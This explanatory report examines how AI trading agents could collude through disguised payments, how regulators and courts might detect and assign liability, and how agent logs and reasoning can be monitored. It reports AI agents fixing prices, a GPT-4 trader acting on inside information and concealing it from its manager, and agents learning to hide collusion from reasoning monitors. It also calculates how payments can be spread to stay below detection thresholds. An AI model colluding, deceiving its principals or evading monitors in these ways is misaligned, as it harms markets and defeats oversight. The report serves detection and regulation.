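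Many traders look for such gifts. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimate that traders made $40 million from inconsistent prices on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 45 cents, and the opposite contract costs 50, anyone who buys both is sure of a 5-cent profit. Traders looking for such discrepancies would probably notice a weather contract priced 10 cents too low. However, the $40 million also shows that wrong prices are common and sometimes last long enough to exploit.

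Colluders can avoid trading with most strangers by setting prices inside the bid-ask gap, but the gap then limits how much money each round trip can transfer. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured the gap in 600 Polymarket markets. For contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents, it was typically 4% of the price, or about 2 cents. Transferring $8,000 would therefore take round trips in 400,000 contracts, worth about $200,000. For contracts under 10 cents, the gap was typically about 18% of the price, so the same transfer would take round trips in contracts worth about $44,000. Surveillance teams therefore have good reason to watch cheap and thinly traded contracts closely.

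Privately negotiated contracts are harder to police, because no stranger can step in and there may be no market price to compare them with.

### How much can hide in ordinary trading

Even honest trades differ from the market price by varying amounts. Suppose an investigator calculates how many dollars A gained or lost relative to the market price on each trade with B. If both are honest and equally skilled, these amounts average zero. Let *s* be their standard deviation. Random gains and losses partly cancel, so the total over *n* trades typically differs from zero by only *s*√*n*.

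Now suppose that A also hides an average payment of *m* in each trade. The payments add up to *nm*. Dividing this by the typical random total shows how far the payments stand out:

*z* = *nm* / (*s*√*n*) = *m*√*n* / *s*

If the investigator looks into every pair whose losses exceed some threshold *z*, the hidden total that would just reach it is *zs*√*n*. With *s* = $100 and *z* = 3, the limits are:

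| Trades between the pair | Hidden total | Average per trade |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3,000 | $30 |
| 10,000 | $30,000 | $3 |
| 1,000,000 | $300,000 | $0.30 |

By making a hundred times as many trades, A and B can hide only ten times as much money. A single payment of $8,000 would have a *z* of 80 and be obvious. To bring it below 3, A and B would have to spread it over 712 trades, which would take almost three years at one trade every working day. Agents that trade with each other hundreds of times a day could do it within a week.

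These limits overstate how much colluders could safely hide, because luck also affects the result. A pair that hid exactly $30,000 in 10,000 trades would exceed the threshold half the time. To have about a 98% chance of staying below it, the pair could hide only $10,000.

Some honest pairs will also set off alarms. Each has a 0.135% chance of exceeding a threshold of 3 by luck, so about 1,350 in a million will do so. If there were also 100 guilty pairs, each hiding $30,000, about 50 of them would set off an alarm, and roughly 96% of all alarms would be false. Raising the threshold to 4.75 would cut the false alarms to about one, but the amount a pair could hide in 10,000 trades would rise to $47,500.

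In real trading, honest misses do not always average zero. A customer who always buys from the same dealer may lose $2 a trade to the dealer's ordinary markup. After 22,500 trades, that customer reaches a *z* of 3 without having hidden anything. The test would eventually flag the weather agent with poor forecasts too. With enough trades, it flags nearly every pair in which one side has a lasting advantage, and the investigator still has to find out what causes the advantage.

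### Making the limit tighter

A better benchmark reduces *s*. If the investigator compares each trade with the day's closing price, an honest trade at ten in the morning may look badly priced only because the market moved in the afternoon. Comparing it with the bids and offers at the time of the trade might reduce *s* from $100 to $20, which would lower the amount that could be hidden in 10,000 trades from $30,000 to $6,000. For an unusual private contract, *s* might be $1,000 and the limit $300,000.

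Good benchmarks need detailed records, and Polymarket's live order book feed leaves out who traded. Dubach found that guessing from this feed whether the buyer or the seller started a trade gives the right answer only about 59% of the time. On Nasdaq, a standard method is right for about 81% of trades. Researchers who need to know which side started a Polymarket trade therefore have to use the blockchain.

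Pooling matters because colluders can divide a payment among several products. If A and B spread their 10,000 trades evenly over ten products and the investigator checks each product separately, the pair can hide about $9,500 in each, or $95,000 in all. Checking all the trades together brings the limit back to $30,000. In the United States, this would often mean combining data from two regulators, since the SEC oversees stocks while the CFTC oversees futures and most swaps.

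Ownership data helps for the same reason. If B divides the trades among 25 accounts that nobody has connected, each account can receive $6,000 unnoticed, for a total of $150,000.

A Polymarket wallet named monasa shows how thinly losses can be spread. Sirolly and colleagues found that it sold 12,000 contracts to three other wallets and bought them back, then did the same with new sets of three, 280 times in a few hours. In the trades they list, it sold at 0.2 cents and bought back at 0.1 cents. If it kept to those prices, it gained about $3,400, while no other wallet lost more than about $4. The wallets' creation times gave the scheme away. Monasa traded this way with more than 1,800 wallets in this market and one other, and all of them were created within an 18-minute period. One person probably owned all the wallets, including monasa, in which case no money changed owners. If the wallets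 had different owners, the same pattern would be a money pass.

The investigator can also test only the pairs that have a motive. If 1,000 of the million pairs bid against each other in the same auctions, a threshold of 3 produces one or two false alarms among them instead of 1,350. The investigator can then narrow the search by date. If A's agent pays B's agent only in the days after an auction, and 400 of their 10,000 trades fall in those days, a test of those 400 would detect anything much above $6,000. But both steps require auction records that a financial regulator may not have.

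### What studies of wash trading have found

Investigators seldom learn which trades were honest, so it is hard to establish how well such searches work on real data. The nearest evidence concerns wash trading to inflate volume, which some exchanges and traders do to make a market look busy and others do in the hope of earning rewards for heavy use.

Centralised crypto exchanges usually do not publish who traded with whom. *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) explains that outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether a single trade is artificial and have to look for statistical traces. Cong and colleagues did this in 2023 by comparing trade sizes on regulated and unregulated exchanges. They checked how often each first digit appeared, how often traders chose round numbers, and how common very large trades were. From the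 differences, they estimated that more than 70% of the reported volume on unregulated exchanges was wash trading.

Aloosh and Li tested one exchange more directly and found a far lower figure. In leaked records from Mt. Gox, a now-defunct bitcoin exchange, trades with the same account on both sides made up 1.4% of volume between 2011 and 2013. The 70% estimate could still be right, because it covered different exchanges and years, and Aloosh and Li's test would miss trades between two accounts held by the same person.

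Sirolly and colleagues tried to catch traders with many accounts on Polymarket. They first score each wallet by how consistently it closes its positions. They then repeatedly replace each wallet's score with the average of its starting score and the average score of the wallets it trades with. Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other keep a score of 1. An honest market maker may also close every position, but if its customers average 0.3, its score falls to about 0.65. The method flags a trade when both wallets score above a threshold, which it sets between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market.

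It flagged about 24% of all contracts traded on Polymarket between November 2022 and October 2025. The weekly share peaked near 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. Round trips between two wallets, the simplest pattern to look for, made up only 7.5% to 14.6% of the total, depending on how quickly the wallets had to reverse the trade. The likely motive was an expected giveaway of digital tokens to active users. Polymarket also charged no trading fees and did not check identities.

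The research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that wash trading made up about a third of volume on Polymarket's 2024 presidential market, but Sirolly and colleagues' method flagged nothing in the main Trump and Harris contracts, because no threshold cleanly separated suspected wash traders from everyone else. Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, considers claims of manipulation exaggerated or politically driven, according to TokenPost. Sirolly and colleagues do not accuse Polymarket itself, which said it was reviewing the findings (Fortune, 2025).

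Dubach found much less in 600 markets over four weeks in early 2026. Dubach counted a trade as suspect if one wallet was on both sides, or if two wallets traded again with their roles reversed within about four minutes. The median market had a suspect share of 0.97%, and the highest had 22.2%. Dubach calls these figures a lower bound because the test misses schemes with more than two wallets, but it could also flag trades between two honest trading programs. The period was also different, so both results may be right.

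The choice of test can affect what an investigator finds as much as the market does. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) applied three tests to meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes. One test looked for trading that left no position at risk, and it caught about 75% of the suspected cases, all of which the other two tests missed.

None of these methods would do much to detect the payments between A's and B's agents. Sirolly and colleagues' method ignores prices and looks for groups that trade almost entirely among themselves. If the two agents did 98% of their trading with other traders, the payments between them would barely change their scores. At its standard settings, the method also did not flag monasa's trades.

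### AI tools for regulators

Regulators are adding AI to this work. CFTC chairman Michael Selig spoke about his agency's use of AI in October 2026, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026), an early December article covering the United States, Europe and Asia, describes agencies using AI to monitor exposures and communication. No regulator appears to have published how often these tools find real misconduct or raise false alarms.

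EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) reports that the CFTC also planned a forum on how autonomous agents might operate in US derivatives markets and what safeguards they would need. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that the CFTC's Selig promised a "grounded" approach that is mindful of the risks and asked the industry for its views.

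AI cannot remove the statistical limit. If honest misses follow a bell curve and the hidden payment is the same in every trade, no method can detect the payment from those misses better than adding them up. AI is more likely to help by estimating a fair price for an unusual contract, connecting accounts with the same owner, or noticing that payments follow auctions. It could also review 1,350 alarms faster than people can.

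Another promising approach is to combine trade data with messages. *AI surveillance tool brings prediction markets under compliance watch* (Cohen, 2026) describes a tool from the compliance company MyComplianceOffice that links employees' chats on Slack and Telegram with their bets on prediction markets. A firm could similarly link its own agents' logs with their trades, but an exchange would normally have only the trades.

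### Collusion without a suspicious payment

Some collusion would escape even a perfect search for disguised transfers. KeySpan's swap was public and may have been fairly priced. If a company signed such a swap in the United States today, a swap data repository would have records of both the swap and the bank's offsetting contract with the company's rival. A search could find that the same bank had contracts of the same size with two competitors, but banks offset their swaps every day. The suspicious part was how KeySpan bid in a different market, and even the agencies that examined those bids disagreed about them.

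Tacit collusion involves no transfer. If two agents have learned to compete less, neither loses money to the other, so *m* is zero and more trades between them will not help detect the collusion. The same is true if they take turns winning auctions. An investigator would have to study how each agent responds when the other competes harder. Tran and Yu could test that in a copy of the market, but a regulator with only trade records has to wait until one agent competes harder on its own.

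## Who is responsible when agents collude

If an investigator catches A's agent selling cheap weather contracts to B's agent, an authority may still have to show three things before it can punish anyone: that the rivals had an agreement, that somebody intended the wrongdoing, and that the agents' trades legally count as the act of a particular firm or person. Most of the relevant law comes from cases about people or about programs that followed fixed instructions. No court appears to have ruled on collusion that AI agents devised by themselves.

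### Was there an agreement?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements between firms and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. Both rules allow a firm to watch its rivals and adapt to them. Tacit collusion between two petrol stations is therefore usually legal, even if drivers pay as much as a cartel would charge.

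Courts can infer an agreement from conduct, but similar conduct alone is not enough. US judges look for further evidence, such as an action that would have hurt a firm unless its rivals were cooperating. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the EU's top court ruled that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

A disguised payment can supply that extra evidence. A's agent sold at 40 cents when strangers were paying 50, and B's agent stayed out of an auction for metal its firm wanted. Each act is odd on its own, and together they look like a payment and the favour it bought. The authority would still have to rule out bad forecasting. The judges in the titanium dioxide case accepted innocent reasons for small trades between rivals. But if the authority can prove that the firms rigged the auction, US law does not require it to show that the mine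 lost money.

The answer is less clear if the agents never exchanged messages. B's agent might learn by trial and error that cheap contracts arrive after it stays out of an auction, while A's agent learns that selling them keeps B's agent away. The US Supreme Court has described a conspiracy as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", and it is debatable whether software can make one. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a binding contract even if no person knew of their actions. A firm that relies on this rule to enforce its agent's purchases would find it awkward to argue that the agent cannot agree to anything.

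Even an explicit proposal between agents might not prove that their firms knew about it. In 2016 the EU's top court considered a Lithuanian booking system whose administrator had sent travel agencies a message about capping discounts at 3%. The court held that a judge could presume that agencies aware of the message had joined the scheme, unless they had distanced themselves from it. But sending the message did not by itself prove that the agencies had read it. If only firm B's agent reads a proposal from firm A's agent, a court would have to decide whether firm B was aware of it.

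People can also use agents to conceal an agreement among themselves. Linklaters' *Agentic ai* describes competitors that put hidden text in their regular publications so that each other's agents will raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. The channel is new, but responsibility is easier to assign here than when agents learn to cooperate by themselves, because the competitors know what they are doing.

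### Rivals that use the same software

Most of the recent litigation is about rivals that took pricing advice from the same software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), hotel guests sued Las Vegas casino hotels that licensed such a program. The guests first alleged that the hotels had conspired with each other, but on appeal they challenged only each hotel's licence with the vendor, according to Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*. The appeals court ruled for the hotels, which were free to ignore the software's recommendations. The guests petitioned against the ruling, arguing that it would exempt such licences from section 1 of the Sherman Act whatever their effect on competition, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

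On 29 July 2026, a different appeals court revived a similar suit against casino hotels in Atlantic City. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, the plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave the software private data on prices and occupancy, and that it pooled the data to set room rates. DLA Piper notes that the court distinguished the case from the Las Vegas one. The plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations.

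These cases suggest that two firms do not break the law merely by buying agents from the same developer. The risk is greater if the developer uses each firm's private bids to advise the other, because neither firm is then deciding on its own. Herbert Hovenkamp, in *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, argues that it should not matter that the software is a tool rather than a competitor.

US prosecutors take a similar view. Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the Department of Justice, said in 2026 that algorithmic conduct is not "beyond the reach of criminal antitrust enforcement", according to Mondaq's *collusion by code*. Mondaq's *old crime new code* reports that Glad expects software to make collusion easier to detect, because it leaves logs, queries and timestamps. That is probably true of firms that share a pricing program, but less true of agents that communicate only through trades,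 since their logs may contain only orders.

Some authorities have acted without waiting for evidence of a cartel. In May 2026, according to the law firm Bristows, the Danish competition authority formally warned the maker of an AI accounting assistant that compared its users' fees. The assistant might, for example, suggest that carpenters in Copenhagen raise their prices if they charged less than the local average.

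### Rules against sham trades

An authority that cannot prove a cartel may still be able to act against the trades themselves. Cartel law and trading rules require different evidence:

| Rule | What it prohibits | Must the authority prove intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | Agreements that restrain trade | In criminal cases |
| EU treaty, Article 101 | Agreements and concerted practices | No, but fines require intent or negligence |
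| US ban on fictitious sales | Trades that only appear to be genuine | Usually |
| US Regulation 1.38(a) | Futures trades on an exchange that are not open and competitive | The text does not mention it |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12(1)(a) | Trades likely to mislead others about supply, demand or price, or to fix an artificial price | No |
| EU directive on criminal penalties for market abuse | Serious manipulation | Yes |

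A trader accused under Article 12(1)(a) of the Market Abuse Regulation can defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed a practice the regulator accepts. The regulation mainly covers instruments that trade on exchanges and similar venues, or whose value is linked to such instruments, so a private bet on whether a ship will dock by Friday could fall outside it.

Regulation 1.38(a) has a similar limit, since it applies only to trades made on an exchange or under its rules. Within that limit, it may cover payments that the ban on fictitious sales would miss. Suppose A's agent uses futures to pay B's agent, and both hold their positions until the contracts expire. Each side has taken a real risk, so it is harder to call the sale fictitious. But if the agents arranged the trade in advance to keep other traders out, they did not make it openly and competitively, as the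 regulation requires.

These rules would do little about tacit collusion, which doesn't require a sham trade, or about a genuine contract like KeySpan's swap. Any case against such a swap must be based on its effect on competition.

### What does it mean for software to intend something?

Joe Hall, a securities lawyer at Davis Polk, points out that market manipulation law assumes that someone intends to mislead the market. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) quotes him as saying that agentic AI "threatens that construction in a particularly direct way".

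Courts have so far dealt with software by looking at the people behind it. Michael Coscia, an American trader, used programs to move prices by placing large orders and cancelling them almost immediately. At Coscia's trial in 2015, the programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the orders to act as decoys. The jury therefore had direct evidence of what Coscia meant the programs to do, and convicted him.

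A contract dispute in Singapore led to a more general rule about whose knowledge counts when programs trade. In 2017 a program owned by the trading firm B2C2 sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange Quoine cancelled the trades. One issue was whether B2C2 had known that the buyers were making a mistake. The court ruled for B2C2 in 2020. Because the programs always gave the same output for the same input, most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known when writing the code and up to the time of the trades.

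That approach works less well for an agent built on a language model, which may decide differently on identical inputs. Its developer may never have thought about metal auctions, and firm A may have told it only to keep costs down. If the agent worked out the weather trade on its own, neither the developer nor the firm intended a sham sale.

The agent's own notes could fill part of this gap. Fable 5's reference to "plausible deniability" would be damaging evidence if a human trader had written it. Coming from an AI agent, it may show the purpose of the scheme, but it does not show that anyone at the firm knew about it. However, if an employee reads such a note and leaves the agent running, the firm can no longer say it was unaware.

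### Who answers for the agent's trades?

The OneChicago money passes show how US law can hold one person liable for another's trades. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois reasoned that John Briner had made Matthew Marcus an agent of both Briner and his law firm by giving Marcus the password to the firm's account and authorising him to trade. The Commodity Exchange Act treats an agent's acts within the scope of that role as the principal's own. The CFTC described Briner and the firm as "strictly liable as principals".

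Strict liability meant the CFTC did not have to prove that Briner knew about the money passes. The court also held him liable as the person who controlled the law firm. For that, it had to find that he either had not acted in good faith or had knowingly induced the violations.

A firm that connects an AI agent to its brokerage account does much the same as Briner, who gave another trader his login and permission to use it. He had also signed a customer agreement that made him responsible for every order entered with his password, and a similar agreement would cover orders from software.

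The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the order was a default judgment, so the court took the CFTC's allegations as true and nobody tested the order's reasoning at trial. Second, the Act refers to an agent or "other person" acting for the principal, and an AI agent is not a legal person. US law generally treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

Firm A gains little by arguing that its agent is only an instrument. The agent's trades would then be firm A's own trades, with no need to transfer responsibility from one person to another. A company is likewise responsible if its software floods an exchange with faulty orders.

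Intent is a bigger obstacle. The court found that Marcus had traded "knowingly and intentionally" and without meaning to take a genuine position. He had therefore broken the law, and Briner was strictly liable for his violation. If an AI agent cannot have intent in the legal sense, there may be no violation for anyone else to be liable for. The OneChicago reasoning would then apply well to rules that require no intent, such as the EU ban on misleading trades, but poorly to the US ban on fictitious sales, unless a court infers intent from the agent's actions.

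### Agents that disobey

A line in the agent's prompt forbidding collusion would not protect firm A if a court followed the reasoning in a 1972 case against Hilton Hotels. A purchasing agent at the company's hotel in Portland, Oregon, had threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to an association promoting the city. The hotel's managers said they had told him not to take part in such a boycott. An appeals court upheld the company's antitrust conviction anyway, because he had been doing the job the company gave him.

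EU law distinguishes employees from outside contractors. In 2016 the EU's top court considered Latvian companies whose bids to supply food to schools had passed through the same contractor. It held that a company is responsible for an independent contractor's collusion if it directed or controlled the contractor, knew of the scheme and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. If a court treated an agent that a developer runs as a service like an independent contractor, the foreseeability condition would matter most. A firm would find it harder to call collusion unforeseeable after Andon Labs had published several tests in which the agent's underlying model formed cartels.

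Liability is harder to justify when the agent harms its own firm. In another money-pass case in 2016, a US court ruled against a trader who had moved profits from her employer's account to a company her mother owned, according to National Law Review's *Bridging the Week* (2016). The employer was the victim, and Firm A would be in a similar position if its agent had its own reasons for paying B's agent. Fining such firms would still encourage them to supervise their agents, but it would also give them a reason not to report what happened.

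### Managers, developers and brokers

Authorities can also hold individual managers responsible. Britain's senior managers regime makes named executives accountable for parts of a financial firm's business. The FCA will apply it to wrongdoing by AI, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused regulators of a "wait-and-see" approach, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance managers need about their AI systems. Requiring managers to check every trade would prevent them from using fast agents, but requiring them only to show that a policy existed would give them little reason to look closely at what their agents do.

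The FCA's Mills Review, also published in 2026, found the existing framework sound and proposed no separate rulebook for AI, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden was less confident in *Agents of change* (2026), saying that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that better ways of assigning accountability may be needed.

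Developers and platforms may have obligations too. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may also serve. If a developer trained the agents of both A and B, it may be the only party that can see they behave the same way. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that technology companies could come under financial regulation as their agents start making investment decisions for consumers.

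### Should the law stop requiring agreement or intent?

Goldstein argues that regulators have required evidence of communication or intent because they thought people could hardly sustain collusion without either. Trading algorithms have reached collusive results in simulations with neither, so Goldstein thinks this approach may have to change. Winston Dou, who worked on the same experiments, told Knowledge at Wharton that algorithms can coordinate "without any form of agreement, communication, or even intention".

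Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) that managers who use a complex trading model must answer for any harm its added complexity causes, because they chose it over a simpler one. He suggested training agents on the regulatory rule book and testing them alongside other agents. He was expressing personal views about possible future agents.

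Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech that the Bank of England's *Speeches* lists as "Principals and Agents". Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall warned autonomous agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity.

Making managers responsible settles who is liable when an agent breaks a rule, but tacit collusion usually breaks no rule. The simplest fix would be to punish firms whenever their prices or profits are too high, without requiring proof of an agreement. American lawyers have argued about this for decades. In 1962 the legal scholar Donald Turner objected that a court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will react. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that a firm makes an offer when it raises its price hoping its rivals will follow, and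 that they accept the offer by following.

Turner's objection is weaker for software, since engineers can remove the memory of past prices that an agent needs to retaliate. But an order to remove it would also keep the agent from seeing a rival's price cut and matching it to win customers back.

Punishing firms for results would also penalize those that had done nothing wrong, such as firms whose agents hold back only because of a learning error. Researchers can calculate the competitive profit in a simulation, but nobody observes it in a real market, which was also a difficulty in the KeySpan case.

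US courts have resisted this kind of liability before. In the 1980s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to stop four makers of petrol additives from using practices that made it easier to keep prices aligned, such as announcing price rises in advance. The FTC did not allege any agreement between the companies. An appeals court overturned the FTC's order in 1984, holding that the agency needed evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or of the absence of a legitimate business reason.

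The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed prohibiting certain strategies instead of results. Authorities look for communication between people partly because they cannot see the strategy in a manager's head, but they can test a program by giving it a made-up price cut from a rival and seeing how it responds. Tran and Yu's test for enforcement works similarly. Such tests would be harder to use on language models, whose behaviour can change with a new version or a reworded prompt.

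Lawmakers and agencies have made smaller changes. A California law that took effect in January 2026 targets pricing algorithms that rivals share. It makes cases easier to bring because plaintiffs don't have to first rule out that the firms acted independently, but it still requires an agreement or coercion. The Department of Justice and the FTC asked for comments by 24 April 2026 on whether businesses need new guidance on subjects such as algorithmic pricing, according to LexBlog (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *2026 Antitrust Year in Preview* (2026) predicts conflict between state and federal authorities over such rules.

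Dealing with agents that pay each other does not require such a large change in the law. A payment for staying out of an auction is already good evidence of an agreement, and authorities can punish some sham trades without proving intent. The most useful reform would make firms liable for their agents' noncompetitive trades even if no person intended them. Honest firms would have less to fear from this than from a rule against high profits, because few of them need to secretly arrange trades on an exchange with a rival.

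Liability deters a firm only if the penalty accounts for the chance of getting caught. Firm A makes $8,000 more by paying B's agent than by competing, so if an authority catches one such scheme in ten, the penalty has to exceed $80,000 before the scheme loses money on average. Firm A can respond by supervising its agent better, but if it penalises the agent only for trades that investigators notice, the agent may learn to make less noticeable ones. Hall warned that firms need to test whether an agent values compliance itself or has only learned to avoid getting caught.

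## Monitoring the agents as well as the trades

A firm that is accountable for its agent needs to know why the agent traded, and trade records rarely show that. They can show that A's agent sold weather contracts to B's agent at 40 cents, but not whether it was paying a debt or had misjudged the weather. AI agents can leave evidence that a human trader would not, including written reasoning and a copy of the agent that investigators can rerun. Research on using this evidence consists of simulations, surveys and proposals, and no published experiment appears to have tried it on agents that pay each other through trades.

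### Who is behind an account

Prices and quantities don't show whether two accounts belong to rivals or to one person with 1,800 wallets. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, proposes linking every agent to a principal whose identity others can verify. With a register of these links, an investigator who saw money moving between two agents could look up their principals and check whether those firms had bid in the same auction.

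The register should also record which model each agent runs on, and which version. If A's and B's agents share a model, that may explain why both bid timidly. Ren and colleagues note that vendors update models without notice, so the version a firm approved may not be the one that made the trade.

A register of agents is only as reliable as its checks on who is registering. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Reid and colleagues point out that no widely trusted body issues identities to agents and nobody can compel agents on the open internet to carry one. An exchange can turn away unregistered agents, but it would still have to find out who owns the registered company, a problem that also arose with Deutsche Bank's mirror trades.

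Making identities public could also help colluders. Nasdaq's dealers stuck to their pricing rule mainly where rivals could see their names, and the FCC hid bidders' names in 2008. The Australian framework would let any counterparty check who an agent works for, which is useful to someone who may need to sue. But on an anonymous exchange, it would be safer to show identities only to the exchange and its regulator. In private trading, the parties usually know each other already, so they would lose little privacy.

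### Joining two firms' logs

Ren and colleagues surveyed research on how to record what trading agents do, and concluded in November 2026 that no single firm's records can settle whether agents collude. Firm A's log might show only that its agent sold weather contracts to reduce risk. Firm B's might show that its agent skipped an auction on Monday and found a bargain on Thursday. An investigator needs both logs to see that the bargain came from the firm that won the auction, and to find any messages between the agents. None of the studies in the survey recorded coordination across firms in a live market.

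In the scheme Reid and colleagues describe, each firm records what its own agents do and signs each entry cryptographically. The shared identities let an investigator match one firm's entries with another's. The signature prevents a firm from quietly rewriting an entry once an investigation starts, though it does not prove that the entry is true.

A complete log of messages can still miss communication between agents, because they may use something that nobody thought to record as a message. For example, one agent might order an unusual number of contracts to tell another "this auction is yours", and the log would show only an order. The Australian framework therefore recommends monitoring files, code and the timing of actions as well as text. This produces far more data, and someone still has to interpret the patterns in it.

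Existing record-keeping rules leave gaps. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but Ren and colleagues note that algorithmic trading is not on its list of high-risk uses. US brokers must keep electronic records in a form that preserves the originals, but it is unsettled whether an agent's prompts and memories count as records. Six months would also be too short for A and B, who would need almost three years to hide a total of $8,000 by making one small trade every working day.

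The main objection to shared logs is that firms will refuse to share them. The logs would contain bids, customers' orders and trading strategies, and firms that profit from collusion have another reason to keep them private. Reid and colleagues conclude that the rules of a shared market must require both monitoring and data sharing. As a precedent, the United States already requires firms to report their swaps.

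Compulsory sharing of logs would be dangerous if rivals could read them. The lysine cartel held together partly because its members reported their sales to each other every month, and a shared log of current bids would help bidders collude in the same way. The logs should therefore go to a regulator or an independent monitor. Cryptography could reduce how much firms must disclose. The framework describes proofs that let an agent show it has enough money for a deal without revealing its balance. A firm might similarly prove that its agent had not traded with any rival bidder that month, and disclose its full log only if it could not.

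### What the agent wrote before acting

A note from A's agent reading "sell cheaply to B because it stayed out" would show why the agent made the sale, which the trade records do not. Reading such notes after the trade does not slow trading, but it exposes whatever else the agent was considering for its customers. Fast trading would be impossible if the notes had to be read before every order.

Ren and colleagues treat an agent's own explanation as a claim to test and rank it as the weakest kind of evidence, below logs of its actions, reruns of its decisions and confirmations from a broker. In one experiment they cite, GPT-4 played a trader who was under pressure and had access to inside information. It acted on that information in most runs and seldom admitted this to its manager.

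In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested how well language models' written reasoning matches their behaviour in a pricing game much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Nine models each played 300 rounds against a copy of themselves and wrote out their reasoning before setting each price. Lee and Park listed the causal links each model mentioned, such as a rival's price affecting its own price, and used statistical tests to find which of these links were present in the actual prices, sales and profits. The better the stated links matched those found in the data, the higher the model's score for structural faithfulness.

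Four models earned more than competing firms would:

| Model | Share of a cartel's extra profit | Structural faithfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 0.89 |

Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most and openly stated its cooperative aims, but its structural faithfulness was the second lowest of the nine models. In one three-firm game, its reasoning mentioned all six possible influences of one firm on another, while the prices showed only one. GPT-5 had the most faithful reasoning and still kept prices above the competitive level.

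An auditor who looked only for unfaithful reasoning would therefore have cleared GPT-5. One who searched for cooperative language would have caught Sonnet 4.5 but missed Mistral 7B, which used none. Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning cannot be the only safeguard, and their results support that. They go further in their subtitle, writing that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion", but anyone who read Sonnet 4.5's reasoning could have seen what it was trying to do.

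Their measures are also rough. They identified a model's stated aims from keywords and counted a price as cooperative only if it was above the rival's last price, so two firms charging the same high price would count as neutral.

Honest reasoning may be just as unhelpful for detecting a disguised payment. If B's agent sees only a bargain, it will truthfully write that the contracts were cheap.

Software could read far more reasoning than people can, but it also makes mistakes. *ReguSim* (2026) tested language models at detecting suspicious trades. The models' detection scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, fell by 8 to 18 percentage points when the traders' names no longer revealed their roles. Even the best model did worse than a conventional detector trained on labelled examples.

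### Training against the monitor

A developer might penalise an agent in training whenever a monitor finds it writing about price-fixing. The agent could then avoid the penalty either by not fixing prices or by fixing them without writing about it, and the training would reward both equally. Reid and colleagues warn that training agents against a monitor of open messages will encourage them to collude tacitly or in code. The developer would then see fewer alerts and might believe the collusion had stopped.

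A developer can keep the monitor's findings out of training and use them only to start investigations or withdraw an agent. This removes the direct reward for concealment, but the developer can no longer use its most detailed evidence to correct the agent. Some pressure toward concealment also remains, because a firm that replaces every agent its monitor flags will, over the years, tend to keep agents that don't get flagged, whether they are honest or good at hiding what they do. This pressure is much weaker than that of training, which can adjust a model thousands of times, and using evidence from outside the agent's reasoning weakens it further.

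### Running the decision again

Investigators can roughly recreate an AI agent's past decision with one piece of information removed, which they cannot do with a human trader. They could give A's agent the same information it had when it sold the weather contracts, but without any record of the auction. If it now holds out for 50 cents, the auction probably explains the low price. If it still sells at 40 cents, bad forecasting becomes more likely.

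A single rerun proves little, because in one study that Ren and colleagues cite, leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. But if A's agent sells at 40 cents in 80 of 100 reruns with the auction in its memory and in 15 of 100 without it, chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

Such a test costs computing time, and it works only if the firm has saved what the agent knew and can still run the same version of the model. Ren and colleagues list five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision:

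- the information the agent used, with times
- its stated reasoning
- the link between the order and its purpose
- the model's version and settings
- any human intervention

None of the studies they reviewed recorded all five, and no regulator has prescribed a format for such records.

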